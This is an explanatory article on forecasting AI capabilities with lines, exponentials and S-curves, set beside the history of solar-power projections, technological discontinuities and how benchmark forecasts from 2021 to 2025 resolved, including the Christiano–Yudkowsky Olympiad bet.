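# Linear and pattern-based forecasts of AI capabilities and impacts

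## What it means to forecast by a line, a curve or a scenario

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do in the future and how they will affect work, economic output, electricity demand and security. Most forecasters begin with a record of past measurements, such as test scores, investment or the computing power that developers use for training. Some extend the record in a straight line, adding the same amount each year. Others fit a curve that steepens or flattens, or look up how long comparable trends lasted in older technologies. Still others describe several possible futures instead of predicting one.

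"Pattern-based forecasting" has no settled definition. Here it means forecasting from the shape of a whole trajectory, its likely causes and comparable histories. Its opposite is linear extrapolation, which assumes the next change will equal the last one. A pattern-based forecast can still be a straight line if the record and its causes support one.

Much of the record consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, on which testers score AI systems, usually by the percentage solved. Forecasters call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer measures progress. Leading benchmarks often become saturated within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research institute RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues,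 2026).

Since 2024 many of the top scores have come from reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models let developers raise scores by using more computation when the model answers, as well as more in training. This is a good reason to check whether older trends changed when reasoning models arrived.

### Four shapes of growth

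Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. With y₀ as the starting value, a as the amount and t as the number of periods:

y(t) = y₀ + at

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in each period. With r as the growth rate:

y(t) = y₀(1 + r)^t

If a quantity y grows by a constant fraction r each period, then y = y₀(1 + r)^t after t periods. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) periods, or roughly 72 divided by the growth rate in percent. Taking logarithms gives log y = log y₀ + t·log(1 + r), which is a straight line in t. Exponential growth therefore looks straight on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal factors.

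In superexponential growth the doubling time itself gets shorter. A simple version has a first doubling that takes time D and later doublings that each take a fraction s less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is:

T(n) = D[1 − (1 − s)^n] / s

T never exceeds D/s, however large n becomes. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into 120 months. No real quantity can do that, so anyone who uses the formula needs to explain where it stops applying. (Some superexponential curves, such as y = e^(t²), stay finite at every date.) In the 12-month example, growth is at first hard to distinguish from growth with a constant 12-month doubling time. After two years the starting value has multiplied by 4.3, compared with 4 under constant doubling. After five years the factors are about 96 and 32.

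An S-curve, or logistic curve, levels off at a ceiling K:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here k sets the steepness and t₀ is the inflection point, where y is at half the ceiling and grows fastest. Far below the ceiling the curve is almost exactly exponential, so the two are hard to tell apart from early data alone. Schonger and Sele (2021) note in *Intuition and exponential growth* that all or nearly all of the usual textbook cases of exponential growth, including epidemics and new technologies, run up against some limit, so a logistic model may fit them better over the long run.

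A trend break is a lasting change in a trend's slope, while a jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose an index has long gained 10 points a year. If it starts to gain 20 a year and continues at that rate, the trend has broken, and a forecast based on the old line is 10 points too low after one year and 50 too low after five. If it instead gains 100 points in one year and then returns to gaining 10, it has jumped, and the old line is 90 points too low from then on. One surprisingly high reading may be the start of either. A forecaster can correct for a jump by raising the line and keeping its slope, but a break requires a new estimate of the slope, which takes several more readings.

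### Three scores and three continuations

Suppose the best system on a benchmark scores 10%, 20% and 36% in three successive years. Repeating the last gain of 16 points gives 52% in the fourth year and 68% in the fifth.

The S-curve is easiest to work out from the odds, the share of tasks solved divided by the share not solved. The odds are 10/90, 20/80 and 36/64, or 0.111, 0.25 and 0.5625, and each is 2.25 times the one before. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is the curve on which the odds grow by a constant factor. Multiplying by 2.25 twice more gives odds of 1.27 and 2.85, or scores of 56% and 74%.

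The score rose by a factor of 3.6 over two years, or about 1.9 a year. An exponential forecast continues that growth rate, giving 68% the next year and an impossible 130% the year after.

| Year | Last step repeated | S-curve, ceiling 100% | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 52% | 56% | 68% |
| 5 | 68% | 74% | 130% |
| 6 | 84% | 86% | 246% |
| 7 | 100% | 94% | 467% |
| 8 | 116% | 97% | 885% |

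One step ahead, the line and the S-curve nearly agree, and the exponential is only 16 points above the line. Two steps ahead, the gap between the highest and lowest forecasts is 62 points. An accurate forecast for next year is therefore weak evidence about which curve is right. The line and the S-curve stay close for some time because an S-curve is almost straight around its middle. They diverge near the top, where the S-curve flattens and the line continues past 100%.

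Early data also give a poor estimate of the ceiling. Three scores measured at equal intervals determine a logistic curve, and scores of 10%, 20% and 36% give a ceiling of 100%. If the third score is 34%, the ceiling falls to 67%, and if it is 38%, the ceiling rises to 200%. Two points of noise can therefore change the forecast from an early plateau to much further growth. Forecasters know a benchmark's maximum score in advance, but nobody knows the maximum for electricity demand or the number of firms that will adopt a technology.

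### Straight on which scale

All three continuations are straight lines on some scale. The repeated step is straight in percentage points, the exponential is straight on a logarithmic scale, and the S-curve is straight when the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the odds. The word "linear" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster names the axis. One person may call a steady doubling linear because it forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart, while another calls the same progress exponential because the quantity itself rises faster and faster. From here on, "linear extrapolation" means adding equal amounts on an ordinary scale, and a steady doubling counts as exponential growth.

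The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of scale. A percentage score has a ceiling, so progress on any benchmark used for long enough will appear to slow near the top, whether or not the systems are improving more slowly. Task length, which forecasters track as a model's "time horizon", has no such ceiling. Equal steps in a percentage score can also represent different amounts of progress. A rise from 90% to 95% looks half as large as a rise from 10% to 20%, yet both slightly more than double the odds of success.

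*Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (Leicht, 2024) uses "linear" more loosely to mean smooth and steady, and contrasts it with a plateau followed by rapid progress. Computing power keeps getting cheaper during the plateau, so whatever method ends the stall can draw on far more of it at once. None of the four formulas has that shape, and while the plateau lasted it would look just like the top of an S-curve. Leicht presents this as a possibility to prepare for and does not estimate how likely it is. He worries that officials who have heard confident extrapolations and then see a plateau may discount the next warning just before progress resumes.

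### Exponential growth bias

People who extend an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic demonstration, a 1975 experiment, Wagenaar and Sagaria showed psychology students at Penn State a pollution index for 1970 to 1974, with the values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive prediction for 1979. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before (the series is e^x, rounded to the nearest whole number), and five more steps give 22,026.

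In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar summarise the students' underestimates with a formula. If the true growth factor is e^b, people extrapolated as though it were αe^(βb). For most of them, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they used about a fifth or a twenty-fifth of the true exponent. The factor α varied from person to person. With α at 1, a β of 0.20 takes the index from 148 to only about 400 by 1979, less than 2% of the right answer. A straight line, which adds the last increase of 93 five more times, would have given 613. Intuitive forecasts can therefore fall below even a straight line, so the term "linear thinking" slightly understates the error.

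Seeing more data points does not help people extrapolate exponential growth, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Students did better when Timmers and Wagenaar gave them falling numbers instead of rising ones, and about a quarter of them extrapolated correctly.

Schonger and Sele ran a later test online on 25 and 26 March 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, when the news was full of exponential curves. Their 227 participants were students at Swiss universities, in fields such as law, medicine and architecture. They were asked how many infections a country with 974 infections would have in 30 days. One group read that cases grow by 26% a day, and the other read that they double every three days. The two descriptions are practically equivalent, and the right answer is about a million.

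The median guess was 15,000 in the group given the growth rate and 256,000 in the group given the doubling time. Guesses were too low for 90% of the first group and 67% of the second. Adding 26% of the original 974 every day would give about 8,600, so the median guess of 15,000 was much closer to a straight line than to the real curve. Most participants in both groups guessed too low even though more than four in five in each group expected the others to do so.

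Working in stages seems to help people estimate exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) told American participants that infections were doubling every three days and asked them to estimate the number 15 days ahead. Participants who first wrote down four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than those who went straight to the final figure.

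These were quick guesses by students and online volunteers, whereas professional AI forecasters use computers. The bias affects how the public and officials understand a forecast more than how a modeller makes one, and it is a good reason to state trends as doubling times. It is not evidence that any particular process is exponential. Schonger and Sele themselves object to using "linear thinker" as an insult, because straight lines predict well in many problems and other shapes do better elsewhere. On the invented benchmark, a reader who had learned only to distrust lines would have forecast an impossible score of 130%.

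### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecaster attaches probabilities to outcomes. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, the date had been 2060. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116, so a forecast of this kind depends heavily on how the question is worded. It can still turn out right or wrong, and over many questions, events to which a good forecaster gives 20% should happen about one time in five.

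A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, used for preparation, and it need not carry a probability. Sarma and colleagues describe how defence planners work out responses to crises without first agreeing on how likely they are. The planners pick cases that are plausible, have serious consequences and are hard to prepare for. The RAND team wants governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) the same way. They argue that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. They also think narrative methods are better suited than extrapolation to qualitative breaks from trend.

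To connect the two, they recommend triggers, which are observable results, fixed in advance, that require a plan to change. One example is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, and another is AI systems carrying out more than half of AI research. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft under the researchers' direction. Because the review synthesises existing work, its advice rests on argument and on experience from defence planning. It does not test whether agencies that plan this way do better.

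Scenarios can't be fully separated from probabilities, because nobody can prepare for every story, and calling one "plausible" is already a rough judgement of probability. Each added step may make a story more vivid and easier to plan around, but it also makes the story less likely to come true as written. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of doing so. A scenario can therefore get most of its details wrong and still have been worth preparing for. If the steps also have dates and probabilities, readers can score those as they would any other forecast.

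## Solar power and older technologies: how often steady trends break

Solar power is the best-known case of experts projecting a plateau that did not come. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year with projections that run decades ahead. Auke Hoekstra of Eindhoven University of Technology charted the solar projections from successive editions against the capacity actually added each year. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection leaves that curve and runs almost level. His chart covered 13 of the previous 16 years, and every edition since 2002 projected that the industry would hardly grow or would even shrink, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017).

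If yearly additions stay level, total capacity rises by the same amount each year. The agency was in effect forecasting linear growth in total capacity, while actual capacity grew exponentially.

In the main scenario of the 2015 edition, yearly additions stayed below their 2013 level until at least 2035, as critics at the Energy Watch Group noted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The 2018 edition had additions falling to 90 gigawatts (GW) a year by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reports the agency's own count for 2025, which is nearly seven times the 2018 edition's figure for 2035.

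*A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data, then drew the same flat line from there. That would have been the right response to a series of one-off jumps, but solar was on a steep trend.

### The agency's reply

The IEA rejects the comparison. The Outlook "is not, and has never been, a forecast", according to the questions and answers that accompany the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2020* (2020). Its main scenario projects the effects of policies that governments have already announced and backed with detailed measures, without guessing at later ones. The IEA accepts that solar growth far exceeded many of its projections, but attributes the gap to later policies, above all in China, which greatly strengthened its solar targets after 2007.

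A projection that holds policy fixed is not mistaken just because policy changes. But Hoekstra answers in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) that for policy changes to explain the gap between projected and actual growth, governments would have had to add large unplanned subsidies every year, which they did not always do.

Koomey questions why annual solar additions stay level in the scenario when falling prices should lead people to buy more panels. The cost of solar panels has historically fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world has 500 GW installed and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total reaches 2,500 GW. That is 2.3 doublings, so panels end up 40–49% cheaper. A fixed annual government quota would produce level additions, but a subsidy per panel would not. Koomey suspects that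 the model arbitrarily limits how much solar power a grid can take.

The "not a forecast" defence does not cover the agency's market reports, which it does call forecasts and which were also too low. In 2012 it forecast that world solar capacity would grow from 70 GW in 2011 to 230 GW in 2017, according to pv magazine's *Global installed PV capacity to hit 230 GW; consolidation will continue* (2012). Yearly additions in that forecast rise from 21 GW to 33 GW. The forecast for 2015 was 27 GW, but market analysts that year expected 55 to 60 GW, according to pv magazine's report on the Energy Watch Group. In 2021 the agency's forecast for wind and solar that year was nearly 40% above its May 2020 forecast, made when it expected the pandemic to slow construction, as Carbon Brief reported in *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021).

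The agency's 2022 net-zero scenario also has a low ceiling for solar, which fixed policy doesn't explain, because the scenario starts from a climate target and works back to what the world would have to build. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University write in pv magazine that solar additions in the scenario peak at 657 GW a year in 2040. They put additions in 2024 at 593 GW. They examined every Outlook from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate. The agency's errors were mainly in its projections for fast-growing sources.

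### Costs as a random walk

Another way to forecast a technology is to continue its past trend and use the record of many other technologies to work out how wrong the result is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for costs. They write y_t for the logarithm of a technology's cost in year t and assume:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here μ is the drift, the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Economists call this model a random walk with drift. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock shifts every later year. In the more usual method, which fits a straight line through the logarithms, a shock in one year does not affect the next.

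The forecast for τ years ahead adds τ times the estimated drift to today's value. If the forecaster estimates the drift and K from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is:

Ξ(τ) = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)] × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term in the second bracket comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from a small error in the estimated drift, which repeats every year and so dominates at long range. The fraction in front adjusts for uncertainty in K. With five past changes, the typical error (the square root of Ξ) is about 1.5 times K one year ahead, 7.7 times K at ten years and 14 times K at twenty.

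Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. For each possible date in the past, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead using only the six most recent data points at that point. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

Forecast errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Costs seem to have some momentum, so a year of unusually fast decline tends to be followed by another. Once Farmer and Lafond added a term for this, with the same strength for all 53 technologies, the predicted errors closely matched the real ones. They had chosen that strength to fit the errors, which makes the match in overall size less impressive, but adjusting one number could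 not have guaranteed a good fit at all twenty forecast lengths. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than forecast.

Some of the 53 trends did break. Farmer and Lafond did not model the breaks, but their total forecast errors include the errors the breaks caused, and they conclude that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their sample favours that conclusion because they used each technology's complete record to decide which ones to drop. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity. Someone making a forecast partway through one of those records could not have known whether the improvement would last.

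For solar panels, they had 33 yearly price changes, an average fall of about 10% a year and a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. Their parameters give a median price of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to $1.18. They put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The range is very wide even though most people would call the price record steady, so a single trend line drawn 17 years ahead leaves out most of the information in the record.

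The method forecasts panel prices, not how many people will buy them, so it could not simply have replaced the agency's projections. It can, however, estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. Farmer and Lafond consider a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much as solar and, like coal, has no long-run price trend. If solar's price trends downward by 10% a year, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years.

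*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the plain time trend with Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though it includes a cause of the decline. When production grows exponentially, the two rules give the same forecast, so production data improve a forecast mainly when production's growth rate changes.

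### Jumps worth a century

Random-walk forecasts allow for many small shocks, but a single huge advance is a different danger. AI Impacts, a project that studies the prospects for advanced AI, looked for historical cases of such advances. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress. Since five years have passed, the jump is worth 95 years.

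Of the 38 trends the researchers examined, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred. Some of these jumps depended on patchy data or an unclear earlier trend. When the researchers kept only the jumps of over a hundred years that they judged to be clear departures, 12 trends remained, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps.

Nuclear weapons, for example, raised the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years' worth of earlier progress. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, raised the speed of sending a short message across the ocean by 2,085 years' worth. Until then, messages had gone by ship.

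These sizes depend a lot on how slow the earlier trend was. If a quantity grows by 1% a year, a sudden doubling is a 70-year jump. If it doubles every year, a ten-year jump means multiplying it by about 1,000. A very large surprise in a fast trend can therefore fail to count as a jump on this measure. The ratings of the best chess programs, for instance, showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

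The count also depends on which curve the researchers extend, because the wrong curve can make a jump look bigger than it was. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. AI Impacts also fitted a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper faster than any exponential, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that.

Some inventions also changed the slope of a trend. After the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. Flight speed records had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, and from 1956 they rose by 129 miles per hour each year.

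The researchers began with inventions that people already suspected of causing jumps, then looked for measures on which to check them, so 15 out of 38 should not be read as the chance that a technology will leap ahead by a century. Discover reported that they also offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. The project's instructions to outside researchers, quoted by Nuño Sempere in *Discontinuous Progress*, were to check technologies "which others purport were discontinuous". If the 38 had come from a pool of 300 comparable trends and the other 262 had no jump of that size, the true share would be 5%, not 39%.

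AI Impacts acknowledges this and calls its figures a loose upper bound. Even that bound may not hold, because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. Their rates per measurement are more useful to a forecaster. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were clear jumps of more than a century, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Farmer and Lafond selected for steady improvement, and AI Impacts selected for suspected breaks, so neither sample shows how often an ordinary trend breaks. Both are consistent with large jumps being uncommon but important when they happen.

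### When exponential growth ends

A trend can also fail by slowing down. World population looks exponential on a chart that starts in the year 1000, but its percentage growth rate peaked in the 1960s. Since then, growth has been nearly linear, at about a billion people every 12 years. That was 2.1% a year when the population was 4 billion and 1% when it was 8 billion. A forecast that extended the peak rate would have been far too high. Critics of trend forecasting conclude that past exponential growth is not in itself a reason to expect more of it.

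Every exponential trend must eventually stop. If the human population grew 1% a year, people would outweigh the Earth in about 3,000 years. But a limit that distant is almost no help in forecasting the next 20 years, and people who know that exponential growth must end often expect it to slow immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites the solar projections and the United Nations' birth-rate projections as examples. In countries where birth rates were falling, UN demographers repeatedly predicted that the decline would level off, but it continued.

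The essay's answer is to study the process that produces the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people can still catch it can estimate when an epidemic will peak. An engineer could have worked out roughly how fast a ramjet can fly. (For processes that nobody understands, the essay falls back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it already has.)

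That is good advice, but forecasters can easily overrate their understanding, because even a detailed model can leave out what drives the trend. The IEA had a large simulation of energy markets, developed over more than 20 years, and its solar forecasts were still worse than a straight line on a logarithmic chart would have been. Koomey's objection rests on the single fact that panels get cheaper as factories make more of them.

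Solar deployment no longer grows at the same rate every year, although *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says it does. Yearly additions grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, when they reached 664 GW by the industry's count, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The trade association SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall by 8% in 2026, to 612 GW, the first fall in more than two decades. The main cause is a 24% drop in China after policy changes there, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025*. Repeating the 32% growth of 2024 for two more years would have given a forecast of about 1,040 GW for 2026, while assuming no growth in additions after 2024 would have given 595 GW, within 3% of the figure now expected.

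The IEA had always said that solar growth depended on policy, as it did in China in 2026. SolarPower Europe expects a temporary dip, with growth resuming in 2027 (*Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025*, 2026). The IEA's latest forecast is for 3,600 GW of additions over 2026–2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year, almost exactly what the agency counted in 2025. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the market to reach 1,000 GW a year by 2030 at the latest.

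## Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2025 and how they resolved

Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked sooner than forecasts of solar power, because many resolve within a year or two. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned benchmark forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. He asked for the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025.

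Two of the four benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. MATH contains problems from contests for strong American high-school students, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions in a wide range of academic and professional subjects. According to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence, computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, and experts in each MMLU subject would score about 90%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system recognises actions in short videos. The CIFAR-10 robustness test measures how well a system classifies small images that are slightly altered to mislead it.

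| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters gave 90% ranges as well as single figures. The MATH and MMLU results were above their ranges, and the other two results were within theirs.

Linear thinking doesn't explain the miss on MATH. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasts for the next four years were 12.7%, 21%, 31% and 52%. These closely follow an S-curve on which the odds of a correct answer double every year, which would reach 54% in 2025. The forecast surprised Steinhardt because he had expected slower progress, and he thought most of his colleagues expected even less than he did.

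In 2022, the best score on MATH was already within two points of the forecast for 2025. The odds of success grew almost 14-fold in the first year, then 2.3-fold in the second, when the best score reached 69.6%. The first year looks like a jump, equal to almost four years of progress at the forecasters' assumed rate, though this is below the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts uses. Growth was still faster than forecast after that, and by 2025 leading models were scoring above 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

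### The day Minerva came out

The 2022 forecast for MATH was too low only because of Minerva, a language model specialised in mathematics. Google published Minerva's results on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. The record until then was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the contest might have been cited as a case of people expecting too much from AI. The timing matters less for the 2023 forecast, which was still only 21%.

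The MATH paper found that bigger models did only slightly better on the benchmark. It concluded that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as scale, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. That was a sound reading of the trend, and better methods arrived within 18 months. Google trained an existing large model further on mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

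When the Hypermind forecasters made their predictions, hardly anyone had tried such methods on MATH. The published scores came from two models, neither of which wrote out its reasoning, so the 6.9% record was weak evidence of what a serious attempt with existing technology could achieve. The histories of comparable benchmarks would have been more useful than MATH's own short trend. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year of the benchmark's release. That single case was a reason to give a score of 50% on MATH more than a negligible chance, though it could not have justified making 50% the central forecast.

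The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prize money came to about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. As a check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no limit on the ranges. Even for 2026, Samotsvety put 50.3% at around its 75th percentile. Eli Lifland, who forecast on Hypermind, thought the software might have caused his miss on the MMLU question. On MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with better software.

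### The second year

Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, less than three weeks after Minerva was released. A year later, the best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast. The best MMLU score, from OpenAI's GPT-4, was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile of his forecast. Forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better than his.

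The Hypermind forecasters again did badly on MMLU, although the actual MATH score was within their range. In mid-July their median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that just combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give about 74%. One participant in several of these contests suspected that less informed forecasters lowered their predictions towards the current record because Hypermind displayed it.

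Steinhardt's method is instructive because he published his reasoning in advance. For MATH, he separately estimated the possible gains from better ways of combining many answers, more training on mathematical text, better prompts, and larger models. He could easily imagine these adding 14 points in total, and the actual gain was about 19. He later estimated that about 11 points came from larger and better-trained models and 8 from a format that taught the model to write solutions step by step. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data, and he hadn't considered that a new model might have less mathematical training than Minerva. He rated his own reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair for a record of two questions.

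Sarma and colleagues draw on this experiment to recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. The second year's results support this recommendation, since a researcher who wrote down numerical forecasts and listed mechanisms in 2022 did well, whereas researchers' informal expectations in 2021 had been too low.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

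The largest test of the two main kinds of forecaster ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy) and 80 experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Participants made forecasts and then tried to persuade those who disagreed with them. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests understanding of long texts.

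| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, against 24.6% for the experts. The outcomes were far from independent, because the same advances in language models led to all four, so it is safer to count them as one or two large surprises than as four. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen.

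Some superforecasters had also missed news that was already public. In the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had reached 50.3% in the summer of 2022. They later raised their forecasts.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts forecast faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.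 A general lean towards optimism would also produce this pattern, so the AI results alone don't show that expertise improved the forecasts.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the current trend. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that even the median beat trend extrapolation. Many of the questions favoured the rules because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. On the MATH benchmark, however, extending the trend in early 2022 would have produced a forecast that was too low, not far above 7%.

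One of the tournament's forecasts already looked doubtful in 2023. Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million, but Planned Obsolescence predicted that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. After discussion, the experts had lowered their estimates from much higher figures, while the superforecasters had raised theirs a little. This brought the groups closer together but moved the experts towards what looks like the worse answer.

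### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. It became the subject of a well-known disagreement between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected its course to be harder to predict and its final stages to be abrupt. In November 2021 they looked for a prediction on which they differed and that would resolve soon, but they had trouble finding one.

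Christiano recorded the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in early 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI system would win gold at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that a system would solve the hardest problem at one of them. He would have been much less surprised by a bronze or silver medal, to which he loosely gave 20%.

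AI systems reached silver standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2024. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* notes that none had reached gold just before the 2025 contest. An experimental language model from OpenAI then scored 35 out of 42, enough for gold, according to the announcement that Willison reproduces on his weblog. Christiano later accepted that this had happened.

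The result favors Yudkowsky only modestly, since he also thought gold was unlikely. The usual scoring rule credits a forecast in proportion to the probability it gave the outcome. Yudkowsky gave gold 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result favors Yudkowsky by a factor of two, or one bit of information. Had no system won gold, the result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only 92/84, about 1.1. An observer who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano thought even that might be too large an update, because neither had studied the question very carefully.

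He had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition to far more capable AI, from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he warned that the bet was weak evidence about extrapolating trends, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and about whether progress is smooth in fields with heavy investment, because few people had worked on theorem proving.

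The gold medal was a shock compared with the low forecasts of 2022, but less sudden compared with other years' results. AI went from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025, and several systems got perfect scores in July 2026 (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). In 2025, all the models had failed problem 6, which is usually the hardest. These results look like a quick climb over three contests rather than a slow trend or a single leap.

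The low forecasts also reflect the approach people expected AI to take. Much of the early discussion of the bet was about programs that search for formal proofs and which kinds of problem they could solve. Not everyone put the chance as low as 8%. Some readers with experience of mathematics contests thought this approach made gold quite likely, because a year with several mechanical problems would be enough and there would be four attempts. A small play-money market on the question stood at 58% before a single trader bet it down to 40%, but its early prices were erratic, so it is weak evidence.

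### Where forecasters expected too much

A Metaculus tournament gives a more balanced picture than the famous misses alone, which suggest that forecasters always underestimate AI. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned the tournament in 2019 and offered prizes. The 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, the number of research papers and economic indicators such as technology companies' share prices. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly.

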